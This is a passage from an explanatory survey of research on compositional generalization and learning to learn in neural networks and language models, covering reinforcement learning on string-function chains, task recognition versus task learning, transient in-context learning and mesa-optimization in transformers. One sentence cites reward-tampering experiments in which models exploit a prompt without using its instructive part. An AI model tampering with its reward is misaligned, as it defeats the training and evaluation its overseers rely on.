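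Krishnamurthy and colleagues first fine-tuned two versions of the model on solved problems. Both versions saw ordinary problems with two to five arithmetic steps, but only one also saw two-part chains. Both then practiced chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine components without any solved examples of combinations.

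The starting difficulty may explain the conflict. Both groups used GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from. With eight attempts, as in *Select and Improve*, and a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

That is about 73 percent if p is 15 percent, but only 0.8 percent if p is 0.1 percent. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already solve given enough attempts. The other group started with chains of at least three parts, where a model without examples may have had almost no successes to build on. Starting that model on two-part chains would test this explanation.

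Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, make a similar point mathematically. If a model takes a useful step with probability p, and taking it raises the chance of success by Δ, reinforcement learning favors the step in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ, so it has no effect on a step the model never takes.

Their experiments with string functions also suggest a limit on what carries over from set A to set B. When they left a function out of the reinforcement learning, extra practice with that function alone did not fix the resulting weakness, and the model needed to practice combinations that included it. This is less encouraging than the 64 percent that Yuan and colleagues found, though a model with that score could also be weak with functions it has never practiced combining.

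The format may matter too. The model in *Select and Improve* could already carry results from step to step within an ordinary problem, but it had never been given a problem that named the answer to one part and required it in the next. Two-part examples might have taught it little more than that notation, which would be interface learning.

### When the model must find the combination

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, a workshop presentation by Ma and Anand (2026), supports the position of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The model sees examples of colored grids before and after a change and has to write a program that makes the same change, using a set of 119 operations. When the model was fine-tuned only on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no successes on two-operation tasks. When the fine-tuning included 250 solved two-operation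 examples, the model solved 33.6 percent of two-operation tasks at least once in 64 attempts.

In these tasks, the model must find the right operations, which were given in the string problems. Each additional operation makes the search much larger. With 119 operations, there are 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million sequences of three, although many do not fit together. This growth may explain why two-operation examples hardly helped with longer programs. A model fine-tuned without three-operation examples solved 1.0 percent of three-operation tasks, while one fine-tuned with 250 such examples solved 9.2 percent.

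Ma and Anand also show how shortcuts can ruin the training. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically gives the same result as a single operation, rotating it by 180 degrees. Even if a program has no such shortcut, the examples in the prompt may happen to fit a simpler program. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model solved two-operation tasks at least once in 64 attempts, depending on its training data.

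| Programs in the training data | Prompt examples chosen to rule out simpler programs | Ordinary prompt examples |
|---|---|---|
| No single-operation equivalent | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Single-operation equivalent | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A researcher could therefore train a model on many apparent combinations and wrongly conclude that it cannot learn to combine components, when it has had almost no practice at it.

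The two studies still differ on fine-tuning. Ma and Anand found that it was the main source of success, while reinforcement learning added only 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing measurable at 256 or more. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same pairs worked far worse than reinforcement learning. Their fine-tuning data came from the model's own correct answers, which may have favored easy pairs, though neither study tests this.

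### New arrangements and longer ones

A model that has practiced func_1(func_1("cat")) and then solves func_1(func_1(func_1("cat"))) has repeated a familiar step once more. Researchers call this *length generalization*. It is useful and easy to mistake for learning to combine components, but it is little evidence that the model can handle a new arrangement.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that studies often confuse the two. They separated them by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree that shows which calculations feed into which. Three expressions with four numbers can have quite different shapes:

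- (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, because each half does part of the work.
- ((a + b) × c) − d is left-heavy, because the calculations build up on the left.
- a − (b × (c + d)) is right-heavy.

After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than in training and produced new tree shapes, so they had learned more than how to extend a familiar pattern. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on right-heavy ones, even compared with other trees of the same depth. Average scores for each problem length would hide this weakness. It may arise because a model writing from left to right must write the first number of a right-heavy expression before it has worked out the rest.

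*Composition-RL* (2026) shows that a gain on longer problems can be hard to interpret. It joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. It trained some models with two-part problems and others without them, then tested them all on three-part problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Without two-part training (%) | With two-part training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
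| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Combined training clearly helped. But if the three parts were equally hard and the errors independent, the smallest model's scores would correspond to success rates per part of about 74 percent without the training and 89 percent with it. The whole gain could therefore come from solving individual problems better, and the models also improved on standard tests. Even the models without two-part training solved many of the three-part problems, so this experiment does not show a model learning to combine parts from scratch.

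The studies also differ in what they count as a new combination:

| Study | Practice in combining | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs from set A, answers rewarded | Functions from set B, then longer problems |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Problems that integrate two methods |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Solved two-part chains or none, then longer chains | Other chains of the same kind |
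| Ma and Anand | Solved two-operation programs or none | Other programs that the model has to find |
| He and colleagues | Sequences or none | Longer sequences of the same operations |
| *Composition-RL* | Two-part problems or none | Three-part problems |

Only Yuan and colleagues kept the functions in the test entirely separate from those the model had practiced combining. Comparing the studies' designs resolves much of the conflict between their results. A model rarely learns to combine components by practicing them separately, but practicing combinations usually helps. The remaining dispute is about what a model needs when it almost never succeeds at first. Solved examples can get it started, and easier combinations might too.

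### Combining components in the prompt

A model can also learn components in context. An evaluator might show it several examples of func_3 and func_4 separately, then one or two of them combined, and ask it to apply the combination to a new string.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that success depends heavily on recognizing that the task is a combination and matching each component to the right step. In the string example, a model might treat "cat" → "act" as another example of a single function. The evaluator can check for this by explaining in words how the components are combined. If accuracy then rises sharply, the model could carry out the combination but had not recognized it.

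The paper also explains why learning each combination separately is impractical. With 25 functions, there are 25⁴, or 390,625, possible sequences of four. A system that learns the 25 functions and a general way of combining them needs far fewer examples.

### Software that does the combining

An agent's *harness* is the software around its model. It controls what the model sees, runs the model's tools and passes results along. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) proposes in its title that this software can provide the ability to combine known components in new ways. It cites earlier methods, including least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order.

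With the string functions, a harness could read func_4(func_3("cat")), ask the model only for func_3("cat"), and then use the answer, "tac", to ask for func_4("tac"), so the model never sees a combination. If the model gets single functions right 90 percent of the time in this format, the agent should get about 66 percent of four-function problems right, compared with the 15 percent that Yuan and colleagues' model achieved by itself.

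In this case a programmer wrote the part of the harness that combines the components, so the agent's success is no evidence that its model learned to combine them. That conclusion changes if the agent wrote that part itself after working on earlier tasks, because the agent would then have changed how it uses its components, and the change would be in readable code.

To find out whether the harness or the model combines the components, an evaluator can run the four-way comparison on set B problems, varying those two parts. For the price-list agent, whose model stays fixed, two versions are enough. Both get the same scripts for pack sizes and duplicate rows, but one uses the harness from before the first job and the other uses the one from after the tenth. If only the later version can handle a list that needs both scripts, the agent has learned to combine them. To find out whether it also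 learns new tasks faster, the evaluator would have to compare learning curves on lists where the right arrangement is not obvious.

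## Telling recognition of a known task from learning a new one

If the price-list agent gets its eleventh supplier's list right after two rounds of feedback, it may have learned a new layout quickly or only recognized one it had already learned. Its score rises over the first few rounds either way, so we can't tell which happened from the learning curve alone. The same is true of any system that adapts from a few examples, including a language model with examples in its prompt.

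### Four stored slopes

A small regression problem shows the difference. A system sees pairs of numbers that follow y = w × x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25, and has to predict y for a new x. The slope w changes from task to task. Suppose the training tasks used only four slopes: −2, −1, 1 and 2.

A *recognizer* stores those four slopes and weights each one by how well it fits the examples:

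weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / (2 × 0.25))

It then predicts with the weighted average. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the closest stored slope.

A *learner* has no list. It treats every slope as possible, with moderate slopes more likely than steep ones (a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1), and estimates the slope from the examples:

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

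Both formulas follow from Bayes' rule and differ only in which slopes they allow. The table shows their estimates after examples at x = 1, 2 and 3, assuming for simplicity that the noise happens to be zero each time.

| True slope | Method | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (stored) | Recognizer | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | Learner | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 3 (not stored) | Recognizer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
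| | Learner | 2.40 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| 1.3 (not stored) | Recognizer | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| | Learner | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

When the true slope is the stored one, the recognizer is more accurate throughout, so someone who tested only familiar tasks would conclude that it learns faster. When the true slope is 3, the recognizer's estimate never exceeds 2, however much data it gets. At x = 10, where the correct y is 30, it predicts 20, while the learner predicts about 29.5 after three examples. When the true slope is 1.3, the recognizer starts out almost right because its initial estimate falls between 1 and 2, but it gets worse with more examples.

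The learner also depends on a stored assumption that the data follow a straight line through zero, so it would fail if y depended on x². A test with new slopes can therefore rule out a stored list of slopes, but it cannot show that the system would learn a different kind of task.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a version of this problem in which each task has eight slopes. The main model had eight layers and saw up to 16 examples per task. They varied the number of training tasks and compared the model's predictions with those of the recognizer and learner formulas.

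With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the recognizer and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward the learner. To find where the behavior really changed, the researchers gave the model more training data without adding tasks. The extra data made the model more like the recognizer when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like the learner when it was above. A smaller model with four layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

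They also tested tasks halfway between two stored ones, much like the slope of 1.3. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the recognizer. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the recognizer but worse than the learner, and one trained on 32,768 matched the learner.

This is a good example of unintended learning to learn because the training objective favored the recognizer. The model trained only on the stored tasks, and no method has a lower error on those tasks than the recognizer. Above the threshold, the model instead used a method that had a slightly higher training error but also worked on tasks outside the training set. The model outperformed even a recognizer with the best possible amount of blurring, which makes it less likely that it had run out of room and stored a blurred version of its task list.

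*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) supports the main finding. It reports the same two kinds of behavior in regression, classification and a game of predicting draws from urns with unknown mixtures of balls. It explains the switch between them as a trade-off between error and complexity. The recognizer has the lower training error, but its list of tasks takes more space to store as the number of tasks grows, and training tends toward simpler solutions. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, closely predicted the transformers' outputs without using their weights.

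The threshold varies with the setup. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, it roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, and it fell when they added a penalty on large weights. The mix of tasks matters as well as their number. Azizian and Hasan (2025) report in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that training distributions with heavy tails, where extreme tasks are relatively common, help a model select the right task when conditions change but make it generalize worse, especially from little data. We therefore cannot apply a figure like 16,384 to a language model, whose training text does not even divide neatly into tasks.

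### From memorizing to general learning

Tasks with new slopes still belong to the family the model was trained on. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, used a more demanding test, with tasks outside the model's training family. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made each task by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and reassigning the ten labels. In one task, a scrambled 3 might have the label 7. A transformer read up to 99 labeled examples and then classified one more image, with its weights fixed.

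As the number of training tasks increased, the transformer went through three phases:

| Phase | Tasks from training | New scramblings of digits | New kinds of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Accurate from the start, no improvement with examples | No improvement | No improvement |
| Recognizing tasks | Improves with examples | No improvement | No improvement |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves | Improves |

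The standard model, which had four layers and a width of 256 (the number of values that represent each example), needed at least 8,192 tasks to learn a general solution. The researchers also trained a narrower model, with a width of 64, 32 times at each of several task counts. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs learned a general solution and others memorized, with almost no runs in between. At higher counts, every run learned a general solution. In a different setup, a model still memorized 16,384 tasks but generalized with 65,536. An evaluator who trains only one model near such a boundary could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

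Model size has a less straightforward effect. Kirsch and colleagues saw generalization only with a large enough model and enough tasks, yet adding layers or width to the small regression transformer raised the number of tasks it needed. Both can be true, since a tiny model may be unable to carry out a learning procedure, while a bigger one has more room to memorize. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the amount of working memory a model has while reading examples predicted its learning ability better than its parameter count did.

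Training on more tasks does not guarantee learning. With small training batches or too many tasks, some models had neither memorized the tasks nor learned a general method after 50,000 steps. When part of each batch used the same label assignment, the models memorized that easy part first and then learned the general method.

The strongest evidence against mere recognition is that a transformer trained only on scrambled digits correctly classified 62 percent of clothing images after 99 examples. Guessing would get 10 percent, and ordinary gradient descent, starting from scratch with the same examples, reached 51 percent. On small color photographs of animals and vehicles, however, the transformer classified only 19 percent correctly. Every test also used ten labels and inputs of a fixed size, so the results don't show that its method works on tasks in other formats.

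### Meta-learners that ignore their examples

Memorization had already caused problems for methods designed to learn quickly. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) point out that tests of methods like MAML normally reshuffle the labels for every task, which forces the model to use the examples. If each category keeps the same label in every task, a single network can solve all the training tasks from memory.

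Yin and colleagues tried this with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In each task, the model saw one example from each of 20 categories. With fixed labels, MAML classified only 7.8 percent of new characters correctly, barely above the 5 percent expected from guessing. They then penalized the information held in the weights that do not adapt to a new task, which pushes the model to rely on its examples, and accuracy rose to 83.3 percent.

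Reshuffling is impossible in many real problems. In another experiment, a model had to estimate how far an object in a picture was rotated from its reference position. With only 50 training objects, it could memorize every reference position, which does not help with a new object. The models that memorized had lower training error than those that used their examples, so the training curves did not show the problem.

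To check for memorization, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on the training tasks before the model had adapted to any examples. If that accuracy was high but accuracy on new tasks was poor even after adaptation, the model had memorized the training tasks. An evaluator can run a similar check on a language model by removing the examples from the prompt. If the score stays the same, the model did not need them. If the score falls, the model was using the examples, but perhaps only to recognize the task, as the slope recognizer does.

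### Random and renamed labels in language models

With a finished language model, an evaluator cannot change the number of training tasks, but can change the examples in the prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, did this with three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, that ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 16 classification datasets and three versions of each prompt:

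| Version | Labels on the examples | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, such as "positive" for a good review | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Drawn at random from "positive" and "negative" | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Arbitrary symbols, used consistently, with no description of the task | Learning |

When the examples had random labels, even the smallest models scored better than guessing, and the smallest GPT-3 did so by about 10 points with eight examples. The examples still showed what the task was, such as judging the mood of a review, and the model could already do that. But these scores hardly improved with larger models or more examples.

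Scores with abstract labels did improve with both. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match the scores they got with correct, meaningful labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which symbol means good and which means bad. That is a single yes-or-no fact, as in Harlow's two-object problems. Ten categories make a better test because there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible assignments, though the model may still know the categories already. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might succeed by mapping the new patterns back to concepts from its training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition.

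Flipping the labels in the examples, so that "negative" marks the good reviews, makes the examples contradict what the model learned in training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes experiments in which smaller models often ignored the flipped labels, while larger ones could follow them. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, strengthened the use of stored meanings more than the ability to learn new ones. The same model may therefore give different results before and after instruction tuning.

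All the models Pan and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the balance between recognizing tasks and learning them may have shifted. But the reward-tampering experiments by Kwon and colleagues suggest that newer models can still benefit from a prompt without using the part meant to teach them.

Researchers still disagree about how much real learning takes place. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) argues that models use examples to pick out relevant knowledge from training and extrapolate from it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that a model's performance on any task in its prompt depends on the whole collection of tasks in its training. This dependence does not rule out real learning, because the regression transformer that worked on new slopes had also acquired its method from its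 training tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) reports that different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, handle recognition and learning. This suggests that the two are distinct processes inside language models and that one model can do both.

### When in-context learning fades

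A model that learns from its examples at one point in training may stop doing so later. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer. The model saw two labelled handwritten characters and then had to label a third, which always belonged to the same category as one of the two. Each of the 12,800 categories kept its label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the matching example or remember it.

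One experiment used flipped labels to track how a transformer shifted from learning from the prompt to relying on memory. If training had paired one character with label 24 and another with label 25, the test prompt swapped the labels. A model that learns from the prompt scores 100 percent, and one that relies on memory scores zero. Early in training, the transformer mostly followed the prompt. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it gradually came to rely on memory instead, and its score eventually fell to zero.

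The model's final strategy was a hybrid in which it memorized each character's label but output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the label did appear, even next to the wrong character, the model output it rather than the other label 98.7 percent of the time. On ordinary training prompts, this would look just like in-context learning.

The regression models below the task-diversity threshold similarly became more like the learner at first, then drifted back toward their stored tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with the same trade-off as before: the simpler method is favored early, but with enough training the lower error of the stored list outweighs its complexity. They report that the time until this happens grows faster than the number of tasks. If so, a model with many tasks might seem to have learned permanently only because nobody trained it for long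 enough. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small model four times as long, the threshold did not move, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change with even longer training.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes another explanation: for rare categories, learning from the prompt is more accurate than memory until the model has seen enough examples of each category. If this explanation is right, a steady supply of unfamiliar material should keep learning from the prompt useful.

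In-context learning can also be kept from fading. It persisted when Singh and colleagues made the matching example in the prompt the same image as the one to be labeled, instead of another drawing of the same character. This also worked in a 12-layer model, although in-context learning fades much more slowly at that size and had not fully disappeared even without the change.

None of this shows that large language models lose the ability during ordinary training. The clearest demonstrations come from small models and artificial data, and real text keeps introducing new names and topics. However, there is some evidence of the same competition in language models. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning. Evaluators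 should therefore repeat the tests after any further training.

### Testing a model whose training data are unknown

Developers rarely publish everything a large model was trained on, so an evaluator usually cannot be certain that a task is new to the model. This uncertainty affects some tests more than others.

| Test | What a positive result rules out or makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
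|---|---|---|
| Removing the examples lowers the score | The model solves the task from its weights alone | The examples only identify a stored task |
| The model copes with arbitrary labels | It relies on the usual names of the categories | It attaches new names to stored categories |
| The model follows flipped labels | It gives its usual answers regardless of the prompt | It applies a stored rule for reversing answers |
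| The model copes with randomly recoded inputs | It has stored this exact version of the task | It decodes the inputs and then solves a familiar task |
| The model learns a task from outside a known family | It has stored only solutions from that family | A similar task appeared elsewhere in its training |
| Models trained on more tasks start to learn new ones | Those models rely on a list of stored tasks | The result may not apply to a different model |

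Random recoding is especially useful because the evaluator can count the possibilities. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet one for one, including those that leave some letters unchanged. No model can have stored a separate solution for each, whatever its training data contained. It may, however, have learned a general method for breaking such codes during training. That method would be a real learning procedure, but the model would only be applying it to another case.

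Negative results are also ambiguous, because a recoded task can be harder to read as well as less familiar. Pan and colleagues found that their models did worse with symbols such as "@" and "#" than with letters or numbers. Before concluding that a model can only recognize tasks, an evaluator should check that it can handle the unusual format in a task that requires no new learning.

For the price-list agent, the evaluator could randomly generate supplier formats with meaningless column headings and an invented rule, such as pricing items per pack if their codes end in an odd digit. The language model may still have seen something similar in training, but that would help the version of the agent before the first job as much as the version after the tenth, since both use the same model. If the later version needs fewer rounds of feedback on the random formats, the improvement is unlikely to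 come from stored solutions to the first ten suppliers' lists.

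## Looking inside for reused parts and learning procedures

Two systems can behave alike on every test and still work differently inside. The small transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, for example, appeared to learn from its prompt but was relying mainly on memory. In an artificial network, researchers can record the activity of every unit, switch some units off and rerun the same task. This can show whether the network reuses an old part on a new task. In a few small networks, it has also revealed the learning procedure.

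### Clustering units and switching them off

The usual way to find shared parts has three steps:

1. Train one network on many tasks, and measure how much each unit's activity varies between the trials of each task.
2. Group the units that have similar profiles across tasks.
3. Switch off one group at a time, and test the network on every task.

A unit that responds the same way on every trial of a task cannot help the network tell those trials apart, so the variance of its activity across trials roughly measures its involvement in the task. Suppose a unit's variance is 8 on one task, 6 on another and 0.4 on a third. Dividing by the largest value gives a profile of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. A second unit with much smaller variances of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.004 has the same profile, so it joins the same group.

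Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks and found that the units formed clusters of this kind. One cluster was active in tasks that require weighing evidence over time. The networks could also perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks.

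Researchers remove a cluster to find out whether a task depends on it, because the cluster's activity shows only that it correlates with the task. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) does this by setting the output weights of the cluster's neurons to zero, so that they no longer affect the rest of the network. It also leaves only one cluster active to test how much that cluster can do alone.

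Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used removal on a network of 256 units that had learned five tasks from rewards. In each task, it had to pick the most valuable offer:

| Task | The offers |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two goods in different quantities |
| Risky | Two goods with different quantities and chances of a payout |
| Bundles | Two bundles of two goods each |
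| Ternary | Three goods |
| Sequential | Two goods, shown one after the other |

The researchers found one group of units that was active in all five tasks, a second that specialized in the ternary task, and a third that specialized in the sequential task, which requires remembering the first offer. Removing either specialized group mainly hurt performance on that group's task, while removing the shared group badly hurt performance on all five.

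The selective failures are the more convincing evidence, because switching off many units could also disrupt a network by pushing it into states that never occurred in training, which would probably affect every task. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen units would be a useful control for the shared group. The researchers found similar groups in all 20 of their networks but switched them off in only one.

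### One ring for several tasks

Knowing which units several tasks share does not reveal what those units do. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the computation by searching for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. The activity around a set of fixed points is called a *dynamical motif* when it carries out a particular computation.

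In one task, the network receives a direction as input, holds it in memory after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the memory period, the fixed points form a ring, and each position on the ring represents one direction. The network's activity settles at the matching position and stays there.

The response period also had a ring of fixed points. To find out whether it was the same one, the researchers changed the input gradually from one period to the other:

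input = (1 − α) × memory input + α × response input

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. The ring was there every time and moved smoothly. It lay in a direction that did not affect the output while the network was remembering, then rotated into one that did when the network had to respond.

They then trained a network on this task and on a version that requires responding in the opposite direction. The network's activity went to different places in the two tasks while the stimulus was present, but the network used the same ring for both from then on. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

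In networks with 15 tasks, removing clusters caused particular abilities to fail. After an initial phase of learning, the networks could also rearrange their motifs to learn new tasks quickly. According to the summary in *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025), the networks learned a new task much faster when it relied on a known motif than when it required a new one.

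A general benefit of practice should appear in both kinds of new task, so the difference between them is good evidence for component reuse, as long as the tasks that need a new motif are not simply harder.

### What pre-training supplied

Battista and colleagues tested the effect of earlier tasks on learning speed more directly. They trained networks on the ternary, bundles or sequential task, either from scratch, after the standard task, or after the standard task and then the risky one. They trained ten networks for each combination of target task and earlier training, 90 in all. For all three target tasks, the networks needed fewer trials after the standard task than from scratch, and fewer still after both earlier tasks.

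The researchers attribute this to a "schema", a set of reusable components, and other results help identify some of them. In a separate experiment, they trained 50 networks and varied the value of one good. The average strength of the connections from that good's quantity input closely tracked its value (R² = 0.84), so the network stores a good's value largely in its input weights. The two goods in the standard task appear in all three target tasks, so a pre-trained network may already encode part of what those tasks require.

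Some of the speedup is probably interface learning. According to Battista and colleagues, new networks usually learn first to wait, then to choose at random when the response period begins, and finally to choose the best offer. A network that has mastered the standard task can skip most of the first two stages, regardless of what it knows about value. The further gain from the risky task is harder to explain this way, because the network has already learned when to respond from the standard task.

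That further gain could come from extra practice of any kind, because no group practiced the standard task alone for just as long. The trial counts also leave out pre-training, so they cannot be used to tell whether it saves trials overall.

The removal experiments also do not show that the shared units caused the faster learning, because they tested tasks the network had already learned. A more direct test would be to remove the shared units from a pre-trained network before training it on the new task. If those units are responsible, the network should lose most of its advantage over one trained from scratch. The control would be to remove an equally large group of units that had no role in the earlier tasks.

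### Reused patterns in monkeys

Animal experiments suggest that brains reuse patterns too, but the evidence is less direct. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in a movement-planning brain area in three macaques. The monkeys learned which of two buttons went with each of two new pictures, then did the same with new pairs of pictures, generally learning later pairs in fewer trials.

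A classifier trained to read the monkeys' decisions from their neural activity on the first pair of pictures also worked on later pairs. When the researchers reversed the correct buttons for the first pair, the old decision pattern did not carry over, and the monkeys took longer to learn than they had originally. In the two monkeys that did the reversed task, more reuse of the pattern correlated with fewer trials to learn (R² of 0.47 and 0.49).

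Each of these correlations rests on nine data points, from three tasks in each of three sessions. The reversed task had both low reuse and slow learning, so it may account for much of the relationship. The researchers also did not switch the pattern off, which is possible in an artificial network. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) likewise found that monkeys used the same patterns of activity when they switched between three related tasks.

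### Inferring which parts a task needs

A system can have all the right parts and still need a way to select them. In the model that Bakermans and colleagues built, six small networks are the modules, and a separate *gating network* proposes which module should run at each step. The model is not told which task it is doing.

In one experiment, the model had to transform a list of six numbers. Each operation moved every number a certain number of places along the list, and the model then added an input. A task consisted of three operations in a row, each of which always lasted a fixed number of steps. After training, each module had learned one operation, and the gating network had learned how long each one lasted.

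The weights stay fixed on a new task. The model keeps many candidate sequences of modules, drops those that fit the observed outputs badly, and copies those that fit well. It could work out a new task from a single run, even one four times as long as any in training.

The gating network makes this search much smaller. A 12-step task with six options at every step has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible sequences. If the task consists of three operations, and the model has learned how long each one lasts and that consecutive operations differ, only 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 sequences remain.

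The researchers also tested the modules without a gating network, treating every next module as equally likely. This version could still infer new tasks with feedback at every step, but it failed with feedback at only a few steps, where the full model succeeded. The components, C, were therefore enough when feedback was plentiful, but the learned way of choosing them, which is part of the procedure, P, was also needed when feedback was scarce.

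This is one of the clearest separations of C and P in a neural network, but the researchers designed it that way. They also wrote the inference method and provided exactly as many modules as there were operations. Like BounceGrad, the model therefore does not show that an ordinary network would separate the two as clearly.

### Learning a task all at once

A changed learning procedure can also show in the order in which a network learns the parts of a task. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’*, compared ordinary networks with networks that had trained on many related tasks. In one set of tasks, the network had to learn a linear relationship, y = Wx, from examples. Such a relationship splits into independent parts of different strengths. For instance, if y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = 0.3x₂, the two parts have strengths of 3 and 0.3.

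Ordinary gradient descent in a network with two layers learns strong parts first. The two-weight network from the discussion of MAML shows why. Let u = a × b be its estimate of a strength s, and suppose that a and b start out equal and small. One small gradient step with step size α changes the estimate by about

Δu ≈ 2αu(s − u)

While u is close to zero, it grows by a fraction of about 2αs per step. If α is 0.01, u grows by about 6 percent per step for the part with strength 3 and about 0.6 percent for the part with strength 0.3.

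The experienced network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It trained on sequences of 20 examples, with a new W for each sequence. Rabinowitz then froze its weights so it could learn only through changes in its activity, like the bandit network. To follow its progress, he gave it 100 test inputs at each point in a sequence and worked out the linear relationship from its answers.

The experienced network learned from roughly a thousand times fewer examples than the ordinary one, and it learned all the parts at almost the same rate. When a part was made 50 times weaker, the ordinary network took about nine times as long to learn it, while the experienced network took 1.05 times as long. Rabinowitz reports the same contrast on curved functions and on a type of bandit task, with ordinary networks learning in stages and experienced networks learning nearly everything at once.

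Architecture does not explain the contrast, because an LSTM of the same design also learned in stages when trained on a single fixed W. The experienced network learned faster, but it increasingly underestimated parts stronger than nearly all of those in its training. When Rabinowitz trained it on a wider range of strengths, the point where it began to fail moved accordingly.

An evaluator could use this as a test without looking inside the system, by building tasks with a strong part and a weak part and checking whether the system learns one part first or both at once. Learning both at once suggests that the system is not just repeating the slow process that trained it. It does not prove that the system is learning something new, because a system that recognizes a stored task also gets all of its parts at once. The system in this experiment was probably not recognizing stored tasks, since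 every sequence had a new random W.

The test also cannot identify the new procedure, because even gradient descent learns every part at the same rate if the model has only one layer of weights and its inputs vary equally in all directions. To find out what a network does between examples, researchers have to look at its internal calculations.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence had its own hidden matrix, which turned each item into the next, with some noise. To predict well, a transformer had to estimate the matrix from the earlier items in the sequence.

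The researchers found that early processing paired each item with the one before it. This turns the sequence into a set of examples, with one item as the input x and the next as the answer y. Later processing used these pairs to improve the prediction in a way that matched gradient-based learning. The simplest case is a single slope w, for which one step of gradient descent is

w ← w + η Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

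Here η is the step size, and the sum covers all the examples so far. Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

A simplified attention layer can calculate exactly this. Attention compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier items, weighted by how well they match. Here, the match is xᵢ × x and the information is yᵢ. One layer can therefore perform one learning step, and several layers can perform several, without changing the transformer's weights.

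Suppose the true slope is 2 and the examples are at x = 1, 2 and 3, with no noise. With η = 0.05, the first step gives

0.05 × (2×1 + 4×2 + 6×3) = 1.4

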